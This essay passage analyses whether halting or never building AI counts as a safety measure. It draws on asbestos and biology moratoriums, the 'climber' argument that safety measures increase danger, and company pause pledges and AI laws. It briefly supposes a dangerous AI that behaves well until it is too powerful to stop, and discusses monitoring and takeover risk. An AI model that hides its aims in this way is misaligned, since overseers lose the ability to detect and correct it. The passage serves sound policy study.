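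NIST defines safety as a property of an AI system, which is safe if it does not, under defined conditions, endanger life, health, property or the environment. Its advice on improving safety covers responsible design and use, testing, monitoring, and the ability to shut a system down. NIST places the decision whether to proceed with a system under managing risk instead.

Under NIST's framework, the same organisation can add a filter to one system and cancel another because the risk is too high. Both decisions are part of its work to prevent harm. Someone who holds the narrow definition can still point out that the framework uses "safety" to describe the system and treats the decision to proceed as risk management. NIST is revising the framework. In July 2025 the White House told the agency to remove references to misinformation, to diversity, equity and inclusion, and to climate change, none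 of which concerns the advice to stop.

### The asbestos dispute

Standards bodies can leave the status of a ban vague, but a court has to decide whether a particular ban is lawful. The World Trade Organization (WTO) ruled on an asbestos ban that one side defended, while the other argued that careful use was enough.

Asbestos is a fibrous mineral that resists heat and strengthens cement. People who inhale its fibres can develop lung cancer and mesothelioma, a cancer of the lining of the lungs, often decades later. France had limited workers' exposure since the 1970s. A decree of December 1996 banned the manufacture, sale and import of asbestos and products containing it from 1 January 1997. The decree allowed temporary exceptions for chrysotile, or white asbestos, where no substitute was both less dangerous and able to do the same job safely.

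Canada, then a leading exporter of chrysotile, challenged the ban in 1998. It argued that the worst harm came from other types of asbestos and from past practices, such as spraying loose fibres onto buildings. Modern products locked chrysotile into cement, and Canada said workers could handle them safely if they followed international standards for dust control, protective equipment and cutting methods. It argued that this "controlled use" would protect health well enough and restrict trade less than a ban, so a ban was unnecessary.

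The point was decisive because trade law permits measures that would otherwise break its rules if they are "necessary to protect human, animal or plant life or health". A measure is not necessary if the government could reasonably achieve its aim with a less restrictive one. A WTO panel accepted France's defence in 2000, and the Appellate Body upheld that conclusion in March 2001.

The Appellate Body rejected Canada's objections. It found that the panel had enough scientific evidence that chrysotile cement was dangerous, including the agreement of the experts it had consulted. France didn't have to quantify the risk, because the law allows a qualitative assessment. France could also choose its own level of protection, and it had chosen to halt the spread of asbestos-related disease. The substitutes might carry some risk too, but a government may ban a very dangerous product and permit a less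 dangerous substitute.

Controlled use failed because it could not provide the level of protection France had chosen. The evidence suggested that a significant risk could remain even where people followed the precautions well, and many would not. A cement sheet releases its fibres when someone drills or saws it, perhaps years after the sale. Builders and people repairing their own homes were important users of such products, and no regulator could supervise them all.

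Canada also claimed that France was discriminating against chrysotile in favour of competing fibres made from cellulose, glass or a plastic. The panel had agreed that the fibres were "like" products, so it could uphold the ban only on health grounds. The Appellate Body reversed the finding of likeness because the panel had left health risks out of the comparison. Whether a fibre causes cancer matters to buyers as well as doctors, and Canada had not shown that the products were alike.

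The ruling supports the wide definition on one point, because the Appellate Body treated a ban and a set of precautions as two means to the same end and did not require a health measure to leave the product on the market. But it was interpreting the phrase "necessary to protect" life or health, and had no reason to define a safety measure. It also let France choose its own level of protection. A government that aimed only to reduce asbestos disease, rather than halt it, might have found it harder to show that nothing short of a ban would be enough.

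France's asbestos ban is a limited precedent for abstention because builders still put up roofs and laid pipes with other fibres. The ban's exceptions also depended on substitutes, allowing chrysotile for a time where nothing safer could replace it. A ban on frontier models would resemble the French one only to the extent that less dangerous tools could do the same work.

### Two moratoriums in biology

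Biologists have twice called on one another not to make something that did not yet exist, which makes these cases a closer comparison with AI.

In the early 1970s biologists learned to join DNA from different organisms and copy it inside bacteria, a technique called recombinant DNA. In July 1974 the biochemist Paul Berg and ten colleagues published a letter asking scientists everywhere to put off two kinds of experiment. One would give bacteria new resistance to antibiotics or the ability to make new toxins. The other would put DNA from cancer-causing or other animal viruses into DNA that copies itself inside bacteria. They asked scientists to wait until the hazards had been better evaluated or there were adequate ways to keep the new molecules from spreading.

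About 150 people, most of them scientists, met at Asilomar in California in February 1975 and agreed that most recombinant DNA experiments could resume under containment, with stricter precautions for those that seemed more dangerous. Physical containment included safety cabinets and laboratories with controlled air flow. Biological containment meant using bacteria so weakened that they were unlikely to survive outside the laboratory. The US National Institutes of Health turned these ideas into guidelines in 1976 and relaxed them over the following years as the feared hazards did not appear. By 1982 American patients could use human insulin made by modified bacteria.

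The deferral gave scientists time to work out precautions and, while it lasted, kept them from making particular organisms. Abstention continued after containment began. The 1976 guidelines assigned most experiments to levels of containment and prohibited others outright, such as deliberately releasing modified organisms into the environment. The guidelines apparently treated both kinds of rule as ordinary parts of one safety document, which is probably the clearest support for the wide definition in the history of any hazard discussed here.

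Success in 1975 depended on favourable conditions. The deferral was short and covered a few kinds of experiment in a small field that relied mostly on public money. Scientists could also weaken the bacteria while keeping what made them useful. Because the feared accidents never happened, nobody can say how much harm the deferral prevented.

Mirror bacteria lack that last advantage. Many of life's molecules can exist in two mirror-image forms, like left and right hands, but natural organisms build their proteins and DNA from only one form of each building block. A mirror bacterium would use the opposite forms. In December 2024, 38 scientists warned in the journal *Science* that such an organism might escape much of the immune defence of people, animals and plants, because immune systems recognise molecules partly by shape. The viruses and microbes that limit ordinary bacteria would probably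 not attack it either. It could spread widely, and people might be unable to remove it.

The scientists, some of whom had hoped to make mirror life, recommended that nobody create mirror bacteria unless compelling evidence emerges that they would not be extraordinarily dangerous. They asked funders not to support work with that goal. They also considered and rejected the Asilomar remedy of weakening the organism, which is unreliable because the danger comes from the reversed molecules themselves. An organism engineered to depend on a special nutrient might evolve to survive without it, and someone else could use the published methods to build a version without the safeguard.

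The call not to create mirror bacteria is a closer precedent for abstention than asbestos, because it came before anyone had made them. The scientists behind it estimate that doing so would take at least a decade. Abstaining also means giving up unusually little. Mirror-image molecules may make durable drugs, since the body breaks them down slowly, but chemists can already make many of them without a living mirror cell, and the 2024 paper supported continuing that research. Companies and governments expect far more from frontier AI than anyone expects from mirror bacteria, so AI developers who agreed to a similar request would be giving up much more.

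The call had won wide support by the end of 2025, but the restraint was mostly voluntary. Scientists discussed it at conferences in Paris and Manchester that year, and UNESCO's International Bioethics Committee recommended a precautionary global moratorium. Nobody had made a mirror bacterium, and no treaty specifically prohibited making one. Researchers still disagreed about how early the restraint should begin. A mirror ribosome, the machine that assembles proteins, would help chemists make useful molecules but would also bring a mirror cell closer. Stopping only at the finished organism protects the most research, but anyone who ignores the request then has the fewest steps left to make one.

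## The argument that safety measures increase danger, and why the definition matters to it

The scientists who warned about mirror bacteria rejected weakened strains because the weakening might fail. In *AI Safety: A Climb to Armageddon?*, the philosophers Cappelen, Dever and Hawthorne (2024) worry instead that a precaution may work for a while, encourage people to carry on with something dangerous, and so make the eventual disaster worse. Whether this counts against safety measures in general depends on whether a decision to stop is one of them.

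### The doomed climber

Suppose a rock climber is bound to fall at some point on a cliff, and she asks a bystander for chalk to improve her grip. The chalk would only delay her fall, and she would climb higher in the meantime. Without it she might fall a few metres and break an ankle, while with it she might fall from near the top and die. If so, a bystander who wants to help her should keep the chalk, even though handing it over would normally be the helpful thing to do.

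In the analogy, the climber's height is the power of AI systems, the fall is a serious failure, and the chalk is whatever safety researchers supply. The simplest version of the argument treats the outcomes as known. The non-deterministic version allows that nobody knows how high the climber will get, with or without chalk, so it compares expected heights. It has four premises:

- The climber will certainly fall sooner or later.
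- The greater the expected height of a fall, the greater the expected damage.
- Chalk raises the expected height of the first fall.
- Whatever makes the first fall worse makes the whole outcome worse.

If all four hold, giving her chalk does more harm than good on average. By analogy, safety measures for AI have negative expected value.

The claim that safety measures raise the height is the least obvious of the four, but it has some support. In a later paper, *AI Survival Stories*, two of the three philosophers and Simon Goldstein observe that researchers will keep looking for ways to make AI systems more powerful as long as the systems stay safe (Cappelen, Goldstein and Hawthorne, 2025). Sterri and Skjelbred (2025) give an example in *Automation and its Discontents*. Training on human feedback arguably made models reliable enough to sell, and sales then help pay for the next, more capable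 model.

One reader who liked the argument nevertheless pointed out that developers seem to be rushing ahead without any promising method of alignment. If they would go just as far without safety measures, those measures aren't what leads them to take more risk. The effect probably varies by measure. Training that makes a model more useful may well speed up AI development, whereas better locks on a data centre may hardly change its pace.

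### Stopping and never starting

Suppose, for illustration, that the damage from a fall is the square of its height.

| What the climber does | Height of the fall | Damage |
|---|---|---|
| Climbs without chalk | 4 | 16 |
| Climbs with chalk | 10 | 100 |
| Stops at 2 and stays there | 2 | 4 |
| Never climbs | No fall | 0 |
| Rests at 2, then climbs with better chalk | 12 | 144 |

Chalk raises the damage from 16 to 100, as the argument predicts, but stopping at 2 lowers it to 4. The climber still falls, as the argument assumes she must, but from lower down. So if stopping is a safety measure, safety measures don't always raise the expected height of the first fall. Never climbing defeats the premise that she must fall, since she can't fall off the cliff if she stays on the ground.

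AI developers have already built systems that can fail even if nobody trains a new one, which is the hazard from existing systems in Gan's model. A halt today therefore more closely resembles stopping at 2, while never climbing corresponds to a decision not to build systems far more powerful than current ones.

The last row is awkward for supporters of a pause, because many of them want time for safety research, which produces the chalk in the climbing analogy. A climber who rests, gets better chalk and sets off again may fall from higher than if she had never rested. A temporary pause avoids this problem only if it lowers the final height or if the research done during it can prevent the fall altogether, and the argument assumes that the fall can't be prevented. Even a pause that does neither may delay doom, and *AI Survival Stories* notes that later doom is better than earlier doom.

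What people stop doing also matters. Sterri and Skjelbred consider a ban that covers only the deployment of AI. Investors could keep paying for research while they tried to get round the ban or turn the public against it. The systems would become more powerful out of sight, the temptation to use them would grow, and when the ban ended, companies would release them all at once. Sterri and Skjelbred think this might be more dangerous than releasing and testing them gradually. Refusing to release a model, which the strict version of the narrow definition can count as a safety measure, may therefore increase danger as the climber's chalk does, while refusing to build it does not.

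The case against giving the climber chalk depends on her using her better grip to keep climbing. If she stays at 2, the chalk can't take her higher and may help her hold on for longer, so there is no reason to refuse it. Similarly, with a firm limit on capabilities, the filters and monitoring criticized in the argument could be harmless or useful.

### An objection from LessWrong

The paper prompted a short discussion on LessWrong, a forum where many people write about the risks of AI. One commenter, who had only skimmed the paper, objected that it overlooks "the central AI Safety measure being argued for", namely pausing or halting. The commenter also said the climber example is a poor match for the proposals of Eliezer Yudkowsky, who wants development stopped. Neither the paper's authors nor anyone speaking for them replied in the thread.

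The objection is right about the example, in which the bystander chooses between giving chalk and withholding it and never suggests that the climber come down. It is less fair to the paper as a whole. The paper's bibliography includes Yudkowsky's 2023 article in *Time*, whose title calls for shutting AI development down. Its conclusion lists, among the replies left for later work, the possibility that people could build extremely powerful AI but choose not to. The conclusion also suggests that, depending on how seriously one takes the argument, governments might ban some kinds of AI research, restrict hardware, or move effort away from some kinds of safety work.

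These remarks show that the philosophers had considered abstention but kept it separate from what they were criticising. They suggest the argument might support a ban, as well as doing less of some safety work. The techniques they connect with their argument are teaching systems human values, inspecting how models work, making systems easy to interrupt, containing them, and training them to resist attacks. All of these are things people do to a system, as the narrow definition requires.

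The paper's title is less cautious than its abstract, which claims only that "certain AI safety measures" may increase the danger and doesn't specify which. The abstract of the version that *Philosophical Studies* published in 2025 has the same wording. "Certain" allows for safety measures that the argument doesn't apply to, and a lasting halt would be an obvious example. But the abstract then assumes, without qualification, that "safety measures" tend to let AI systems become more powerful before they fail. Readers will find that assumption false if they count a halt as a safety measure, but otherwise they may not notice a problem.

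### A ban as a layer of safety

*AI Survival Stories* shares two authors with the climber paper but uses the words differently. It describes four ways in which humanity might survive AI. Scientific barriers might keep AI from becoming extremely powerful, humanity might ban the research, powerful systems might have no goal that leads them to destroy us, or people might reliably detect and disable systems that have such a goal. The paper calls all four "layers of safety". It therefore puts a ban in the same category as alignment and monitoring, much as the wide definition does. But the category also includes scientific barriers, which nobody chooses, so a layer of safety in this sense need not be a measure.

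Humanity is destroyed only if every layer fails. One of the paper's imaginary forecasters gives the four layers chances of success of 5, 30, 20 and 10 percent, each assuming that the earlier ones have failed. The 30 percent is for a ban. The probability of destruction is then 0.95 × 0.7 × 0.8 × 0.9, or about 48 percent. If a ban had no chance of success, it would be about 68 percent.

*AI Survival Stories* also gives its own argument that safety work can backfire, which doesn't assume that failure is certain. Preventing accidents can make a ban on AI research less likely. In its example, an AI system is about to destroy a small city and a safety technology stops it. Because the city survives, the public sees no reason to stop AI development. Some years later, a more powerful system gets past the same technology and destroys humanity. If the city had been destroyed, governments might have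 banned the research in time.

How much this matters depends on the size of the two effects. Suppose each of the four layers has a 50 percent chance of success, which makes the probability of destruction 6.25 percent. If better monitoring raises the last layer's chance to 60 percent and nothing else changes, the probability of destruction falls to 5 percent. But if the accidents that monitoring prevents would have helped bring about a ban, the chance of a ban falls too. A drop from 50 to 37.5 percent would cancel the gain, and a larger drop would make the monitoring harmful on balance.

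The paper proposes "accident leveraging", which means working to turn an accident, once it has occurred, into support for a ban. It doesn't conclude that people should let accidents happen, and in a reply to critics, Cappelen, Goldstein and Hawthorne stress that they favour neither causing accidents nor, in the morally relevant sense, allowing them. Sterri and Skjelbred still doubt that the strategy is permissible if it makes serious harm more likely. They also think it may fail, because a dangerous AI could behave well until it is too powerful to stop, leaving no earlier accident to learn from.

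Better monitoring makes a ban less likely. Under the wide definition, this is a conflict between two safety measures, while under the narrow one it is safety work getting in the way of a political aim. Both descriptions fit the facts, but the first makes it harder to assume that more safety work of any kind must help. Sterri and Skjelbred seem to prefer the first, since their paper is about how to win a lasting ban and ends with a prediction about how "existential safety measures" will come about.

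### Three replies to the argument

The climber paper considers three ways to resist its conclusion, which it calls optimism, mitigation and holism. Each looks different if stopping is also an option.

Optimists deny that the climber must fall, and hope that safety work will become good enough to get her to the top. On the figures above, if chalk left her with a probability *p* of falling from 10, the expected damage would be 100*p*, which is less than the 16 she can expect without chalk whenever *p* is below 16 percent. Another commenter on LessWrong asked whether the argument assumes its conclusion by treating failure as inevitable. That criticism is too harsh, because even a certain fall would not make chalk harmful unless chalk also raised the height she fell from. But the argument is much weaker if good safeguards can make a fall unlikely.

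Cappelen and colleagues answer that safeguards depend on fallible people and institutions and would have to work almost perfectly. They add that dangers and protections won't grow at the same rate, so protections will sometimes lag behind. Small risks also add up over time. A system with a 0.1 percent chance of catastrophic failure each year has about a 63 percent chance of at least one failure in a thousand years.

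A permanent ban lets an optimist avoid a catastrophe without perfect safeguards. *AI Survival Stories* counts this as an advantage, since people don't have to align or monitor a system that nobody has built. But a ban also depends on fallible people. Governments have to agree on where to draw the line, inspectors have to find hidden projects, and their successors have to maintain the ban for as long as the technology remains possible. If a ban had a 1 percent chance of collapsing each year, the chance of it collapsing within a century would be about 63 percent. The paper notes that no accident has yet shaped a technology's development for a thousand years.

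A failed ban is less bad than failed safeguards on an extremely powerful system, though. When a ban fails, somebody starts building, but there may still be time to stop them or make the system safer, whereas the failure of the safeguards may result in the catastrophe.

Mitigation means reducing the harm when something goes wrong. In the paper's example, handles fixed to the rock help the climber get higher, but she can also grab them as she falls, so a longer fall might do less damage. Cappelen and colleagues reply that such preparations usually depend on the same fallible institutions, and that undoing harm is often harder than preventing it. They make an exception for ordinary measures. If an AI system were about to infect someone with a dangerous virus, their argument would not count against developing an antiviral drug, unless such drugs encouraged people to build more powerful AI faster.

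An antiviral, like an email scanner, is a safety measure under the wide definition but not under a literal reading of the narrow one. Defenders of the wide definition can therefore point to at least two kinds of safety measure that the argument mostly doesn't apply to.

The paper adds that a mitigation can do harm without changing the average height of a fall, if it makes the height less predictable. A fall from 4 does 16 units of damage. If the climber is equally likely to fall from 1 or 7, the average height is still 4, but the average damage is (1 + 49)/2, or 25, because damage grows with the square of the height. If she agrees to a firm limit of 4, the fall from 7 becomes a fall from 4, and the average damage drops to (1 + 16)/2, or 8.5. She can still climb up to 4 and gives up only the heights where a fall would do the most damage.

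Holists object that the first fall isn't all that matters, and Cappelen and colleagues give an example that supports this objection. A terrorist plans to destroy a village of 2,000 people, then a town of 30,000 and then a city of 400,000, and you can save only the village. If you do, the first successful attack kills 30,000 people instead of 2,000. Someone who cared only about the first successful attack would let the villagers die, although saving them reduces the total deaths from 432,000 to 430,000. Cappelen and colleagues agree that this would be a mistake, but reply that with AI nobody can be sure that the later disasters are unavoidable, and that a small early disaster might prompt precautions that prevent a large one.

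If somebody arrests the terrorist before the first attack, both figures are zero, so the arrest does best whether we count only the first disaster or all of them. A lasting halt has the same advantage over chalk, and the case for it doesn't require refuting the holists, as the argument against chalk does.

Other holists point to the benefits of continuing to develop AI. People may learn from small failures how to avoid large ones, and AI may cure diseases before anything goes badly wrong. This objection is stronger against halting development than against safety measures like the climber's chalk, because a halt gives up those benefits and some of the lessons, while such measures help people reach them. The philosophers reply that the benefits are speculative and that one would need great confidence in them to accept a high risk of catastrophe. But the four premises deal only with damage,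 so, as in the kettle example, they can't support a ban unless someone also weighs what people would lose.

### What the argument shows under each definition

Under the strict version of the narrow definition, the argument can reach its full conclusion. Filters, monitoring and access limits can all make a company more willing to release a powerful model and train the next one. If the four premises are true of these measures, safety measures as a class have negative expected value. A supporter of the argument could then say, without contradiction, that people should do less for safety and stop building AI. That slogan would be confusing because of how the definition uses the word "safety".

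Some development safeguards fit the argument better than others. Training that makes a model more obedient and useful may well act like a climber's chalk, which allows a higher climb and so a worse fall. Removing virology from the training data takes away a dangerous ability, so a failure of that model could do less damage, but it might also make the company more confident about building a larger one. Under the looser version of the narrow definition, anyone making the argument has to assess whether each safeguard adds more to the potential damage from a later failure than it reduces the harm.

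Under the wide definition, it can't be true that safety measures in general have negative expected value, because a lasting halt is a safety measure and has the opposite effect in the example. That leaves a narrower claim, that among safety measures, those that make further climbing easier do worse than the argument's critics suppose. This claim is still important, and it fits Harding and Kirk-Giannini's advice to judge every effort to prevent harm on its merits, since such an effort can end up causing more harm.

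The argument that safety measures increase danger works only if it classifies measures by what they are for or what they are applied to. Barrett and Baum's definition classifies them by effect, so chalk that makes a catastrophe more likely is not a safety measure, and the argument's conclusion contradicts itself. A wide definition therefore has to go by purpose. But classifying measures by purpose makes abstention a safety measure, so the paper's most general claim needs the narrow definition.

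If rivals keep climbing, the case for stopping is weaker, but this doesn't support that general claim. If any climber's fall hurts everyone, a climber who stops at 2 is still hurt when a rival falls from 10. Cappelen, Goldstein and Hawthorne make the same point about Europe, where a ban on AI development would probably prevent little harm if the United States and China carried on. Stopping alone may be nearly useless, but in this example it still doesn't raise the height of anyone's fall. Refusing chalk to a single climber would achieve just as little if her rivals had their own.

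## What company pledges and laws restrict: training, release or use

Companies and governments have written many rules for AI developers. Some restrict the training of a model, some only its release, and some only particular uses. People who put a rule against training in a safety document are treating not building a model as part of safety, so the scope of each text is evidence of the definition of safety its drafters assumed.

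Pledges and laws are fairly weak evidence of what companies and lawmakers consider a safety measure. The EU's AI Act rests mainly on the EU's power to regulate its internal market, so lawmakers who worried about training might still have written rules about sales. A company that considers a pause an excellent safety measure may also leave it out of its pledges because it fears losing to rivals.

### The Seoul commitments

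In May 2024 the British and South Korean governments announced that 16 companies had agreed to the *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024), a set of voluntary promises. The signatories included OpenAI, Google, Anthropic, Meta, xAI and the Chinese developer Zhipu. The UK government had added more companies to the list by February 2025.

Each company promised to explain when a severe risk would be intolerable unless adequately mitigated, and how it would stay below that threshold. The strongest promise, quoted in Infosecurity Magazine's *AI Seoul Summit*, is a conditional commitment to "not develop or deploy a model or system at all" if a company's precautions cannot keep the risk below its threshold.

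A promise only not to deploy a model would have fitted even the strict version of the narrow definition. By adding "develop", the companies also counted a decision not to build a model as part of safety, as the wide definition does. But the drafters seem to have considered abstention a safety commitment and not a mitigation, since under the sentence a company abstains only when its mitigations are not good enough.

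The promise depends heavily on where each company sets its threshold. The companies agreed to consult governments and others in defining their thresholds before the next summit, in France in early 2025, but a company that sets its threshold high enough will never have to stop. For the promise to prevent a model from being developed, the developer has to forecast whether the model will cross the threshold before building it, perhaps using tests on the previous model.

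### Coordinated pausing after failed tests

A stop by one company does little if its rivals are about to train similar models. Alaga and Schuett (2023), in *Coordinated pausing*, proposed a scheme for this problem while working at the Centre for the Governance of AI, a research organisation. It has five steps:

1. Developers or outside testers check frontier models for dangerous capabilities, such as helping someone develop a biological weapon.
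2. If a model fails, its developer pauses.
3. Other developers learn of the failure and pause work on similar models.
4. The developer contains the model, investigates why it failed and adds precautions.
5. Work resumes only when it meets certain safety thresholds.

During a pause in this scheme, developers stop training the failed model and similar ones, and delay any such training runs they have scheduled. They don't deploy these models, and they restrict access to similar models already in use. They can't restrict access if they have published the weights, so participants would have to keep frontier models behind an interface. They also stop publishing related research, to keep others from quickly reproducing the capability. Alaga and Schuett are less sure that developers should stop doing the research.

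The word "pause" therefore covers abstention, deployment controls and a restriction on scientific papers. Under the narrow definition, only some of these would count as safety measures, although the same failed test triggers all three.

Suppose that one developer's model fails a test for biological weapons, and a second developer then cancels a similar training run due to begin the next week. The first developer has stopped work on a system it tested, which the looser version of the narrow definition can include. The second has not yet built the system, and none of its own models has failed a test. Its cancellation is simply abstention, but the scheme cannot work without it.

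Alaga and Schuett stress that the failed test is one of the main differences between their scheme and a general moratorium. They want a very high threshold for failure because a pause is intrusive, but they also want to avoid missing a dangerous model. They leave open how to balance these aims and how similar two models must be for a failure in one to stop the other.

"Coordinated Pausing" describes four versions of a scheme in which developers pause when a model fails tests for dangerous capabilities. Developers could pause voluntarily under public pressure, agree among themselves to pause, or have one auditor test all their models and notify them all if one fails. Alternatively, the law could require both the tests and the pause. The paper cites a survey of 51 experts, 93 percent of whom agreed at least somewhat that laboratories should pause development if they detect sufficiently dangerous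 capabilities. The question didn't define "sufficiently", so the experts who agreed may still differ widely on when to pause.

### Anthropic's promise to pause

Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, its voluntary framework for managing catastrophic risks, is the best-documented case of a company promising to pause AI development under certain conditions and later weakening that promise. The first version, in September 2023, set out AI Safety Levels, which required stricter precautions for more capable models. PC Gamer's *Anthropic ditches its defining safety promise to pause dangerous AI development* quotes Anthropic's explanation that the levels required it to "temporarily pause training of more powerful models" if its precautions fell behind.

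The next version, Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2024), made the promise more explicit. It describes the policy as "a public commitment not to train or deploy" models capable of catastrophic harm without adequate safety and security measures, and Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025) has the same wording. Under this commitment, the company must have the "safety and security measures" in place before it trains such a model, and if it lacks them, it does not train. Anthropic thus promised to abstain from training for the sake of safety but used "safety measures" in something close to the narrow sense.

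A company can keep such a promise and still change how often it applies. In October 2024 Anthropic replaced a threshold for models that could copy themselves and adapt without human help. Under the new version, a model with those abilities would trigger further evaluation and faster preparation of safeguards, but no longer automatically trigger stricter safeguards. The company also extended the maximum interval between full assessments, which are repeated to account for new training techniques, from three months to six. In May 2025 it narrowed the group of insiders that one of its security levels had to protect a model against.

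Anthropic gave reasons for each change, such as wanting fewer but better assessments. Another change in October 2024 made the policy stricter in one respect by requiring the company to make a positive case that a model was far enough from a dangerous threshold, instead of relying on tests chosen in advance. The restrictions imposed by a conditional stop therefore depend on its thresholds and required safeguards as well as the promise to stop.

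### What Anthropic promises now

On 24 February 2026, Anthropic (2026) announced a complete rewrite of the policy. The rewrite removed the promise to stop regardless of what competitors do. The version in force, *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (Anthropic, 2026), dates from 8 July and was still the newest on Anthropic's online list of versions on 2 December.

Anthropic's main reason is a collective action problem. If one developer paused "to implement safety measures" while others continued without strong precautions, the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace, and the one that paused could no longer do safety research at the frontier. Anthropic writes that this situation has not yet arisen but looks likely enough to prepare for. Firstpost's *Anthropic no longer bound by its own AI safety pauses* reports a statement in which the company also mentioned "heightened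 competition" and a lack of effective regulation.

This reasoning is about how well a pause by one company would work, but a measure doesn't have to succeed to count under the wide definition. Anthropic could accept that a pause is a safety measure and still decline to promise one. But it still describes the pause as a way to get safety measures in place, as it did in the earlier versions.

The current policy separates what Anthropic plans to do whatever others do from what it recommends for the whole industry. It has kept some promises to "delay AI development and deployment", but they depend on competitors:

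- *Anthropic is in the lead.* If it has or is about to have a "highly capable" model and has clear evidence that no competitor soon will, it will delay as needed until it can argue strongly that catastrophic risk is contained. The promise lapses if it no longer believes it has a significant lead.
- *Competitors have strong safety measures.* If Anthropic has strong evidence that every competitor with such a model can make that argument, it will delay as needed until it matches their overall reduction in risk.

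If a single competitor has adopted a much better precaution at a reasonable cost, Anthropic promises to make a significant effort to match it, but not necessarily to delay. In April it added that it would "strongly consider" pausing to make its models safer in other cases too, but it did not specify when it would have to pause.

The first of these promises can end even though the model is no safer. If Anthropic has a six-month lead and delays its next model because it finds the model too dangerous, the promise stops requiring that delay if a rival catches up before the problem is solved. This amounts to a promise to do what Carlsmith calls burning a lead, but not to drop out of the race.

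The policy relies more on public explanation, in place of a general promise to stop. Every three to six months, Anthropic must publish a report on its models' risks and explain why it believes the benefits justify those risks. It may argue that its model adds little risk because competitors' models already pose much the same danger. If that argument plays a major part in a decision to go ahead, the company's board and its Long-Term Benefit Trust, a separate oversight body, must approve the report. These requirements may restrain the company, but it could explain its decision well and still take an unacceptable risk.

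A "highly capable" model is one that crosses Anthropic's threshold for automating AI research. One way to cross it is for AI progress to run at double its earlier rate, probably because of AI's own contributions, so that two years of progress happen in one. If better algorithms and more computing power normally increase the effective scale of training ninefold in a year, the doubled rate increases it 81-fold (9<sup>2</sup>).

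On 10 November Anthropic told investors that it had met the threshold, judging by what it expected from future models and its overall rate of progress. Zinner (2026), in *Derived from Lagging Indicators*, points out that a day earlier the company had published an assessment of its newest model, Claude Mythos 5.2, which concluded, with some uncertainty, that this model had not met it. The statements can both be true because the first is about the direction of the company's research and the second is about one model. But the promises to delay apply to models that Anthropic has or will imminently have, so it is unclear whether the 10 November finding brings them closer to taking effect. For that to happen, Anthropic would also need the right evidence about its competitors.

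### The dispute over the change

Critics objected more to how Anthropic had described its earlier promise than to the argument about rivals. In *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, an Effective Altruism Forum post defending the new version, an Anthropic insider writing in a personal capacity expects some people to be upset that the company is moving away from "binding ourselves to the mast", as Odysseus did so that he could not steer towards the Sirens. The post argues that Anthropic could always revise the policy, and had said it might drop key commitments if other developers did not make similar ones. It accepts that Anthropic is responsible for the impression that it had promised to pause even if other developers did not.

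A reader quoted that admission in a comment on the LessWrong copy and replied that employees had said more than a dozen times that the policy did bind the company. According to the reader, the employees contrasted the policy with vaguer assurances about not advancing AI capabilities and said people should hold Anthropic to it. This is one person's account of private conversations, but it fits Anthropic's own phrase, "a public commitment". *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis by Williams and Freund published by the Centre for the Governance of AI, also describes the old policy as including a commitment to pause.

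Mowshowitz, in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, reports that many close observers think Anthropic broke its commitments. Some conclude that no laboratory's safety promises are worth anything, and ask why others should commit to something Anthropic would not. That seems too strong, since the company has kept other promises in the policy. But the critics have a good point about promises to stop under certain conditions. Such a promise matters most when it is hard to keep, which is also when the company has the strongest reason to rewrite it.

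The change may also be in tension with the Seoul commitments, which Anthropic signed and which state no exception for a company whose rivals carry on. Anthropic could reconcile the two by basing its own threshold on how much risk it adds to the risk from competitors. That would satisfy the wording of the commitments but make them much less restrictive when companies are racing each other.

Coverage of the six-week delay that Anthropic announced on 30 November shows how easily people confuse a delay in training with a delay in release. Johnson (2026), in *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security*, and Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model*, described a delay to a model's release. Eadicicco (2026), in *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety*, wrote of a pause in general release. But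 the explanation from Anthropic that Krym reproduced was about postponing pretraining. The difference matters under the narrow definition, which counts a later release as a safety measure but not a later start to training.

### European law

The EU's AI Act bans some practices outright. For example, nobody may use AI to score people on their social behaviour in ways that lead to certain kinds of unjustified treatment, or to infer employees' emotions at work, except for medical or safety reasons. For most of these practices, the Act bans "the placing on the market, the putting into service or the use" of the system, and it does not ban building one.

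The Act also excludes "any research, testing or development activity" on AI systems or models before they go on the market or into service, though this exclusion does not cover testing in real-world conditions. A second exemption covers systems and models developed and used only for scientific research. A laboratory that built a system for banned social scoring and kept it in the laboratory would therefore generally fall outside the Act, but a company that sold the system would break the law. So far the Act fits the strict version of the narrow definition.

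The Act sets stricter rules for the most capable general-purpose models, those with "systemic risk". It presumes that a model has systemic risk if training used more than 10<sup>25</sup> arithmetic operations. Providers must assess and reduce risks from "the development, the placing on the market, or the use" of these models, so lawmakers evidently thought that a model could be dangerous before its release. The European Commission can require a provider to reduce a risk, or to restrict, withdraw or recall a model. Restricting, withdrawing and recalling a model all concern its availability, and the Act gives the Commission no express power to forbid a training run.

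A company can use the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI, published in July 2025, to show it meets these duties. Signing is voluntary, and Meta declined to sign. Under the code's safety and security chapter, a company may "only proceed with the development", sale or use of a model if it finds the systemic risks acceptable. Otherwise it must first act, for instance by adding safeguards or withholding the model, and then reassess the risks.

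The code therefore contains a conditional stop on development that, unlike Anthropic's current promises, does not depend on being ahead of competitors. However, signatories choose their own criteria for acceptable risk, subject to supervision by the Commission's AI Office. A law's scope is also a poor guide to its drafters' idea of safety. The Act does not cover most research, but the code that helps companies comply with it treats halting development as one way to manage risk.

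### State laws in the United States

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, doesn't forbid anyone to train or release a model. Developers of frontier models with annual revenue above $500 million must "write, implement, comply with, and clearly and conspicuously publish" a framework for managing catastrophic risks. They must explain how they review the risks and the adequacy of their precautions before deciding to deploy a model or use it extensively inside the company. They must also report serious safety incidents.

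SB 53 requires companies to "comply with" their own frameworks, which can turn a voluntary stop into a legal duty. If a company promises in its framework not to train a model under certain conditions and trains it anyway, the state's attorney general can seek a penalty of up to $1 million per violation. The company can avoid this by leaving the promise out, or by publishing a revised framework with a justification. SB 53 therefore does not depend on either definition, because each company decides whether its safety commitments include abstention.

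Anthropic addresses SB 53's requirements in compliance documents separate from its Responsible Scaling Policy, so California cannot necessarily enforce a promise made in that policy. To know what the law would stop, a reader has to check which document contains the promise.

New York's RAISE Act, as legislators passed it in June 2025, would have barred large developers from deploying a frontier model "if doing so would create an unreasonable risk of critical harm". Governor Kathy Hochul signed the act that December after agreeing with the legislature on amendments that removed this ban and brought the act close to SB 53. The amended law takes effect on 1 January 2027. Even the original ban applied only to deployment, so it would not have restricted whether a company could train a model.

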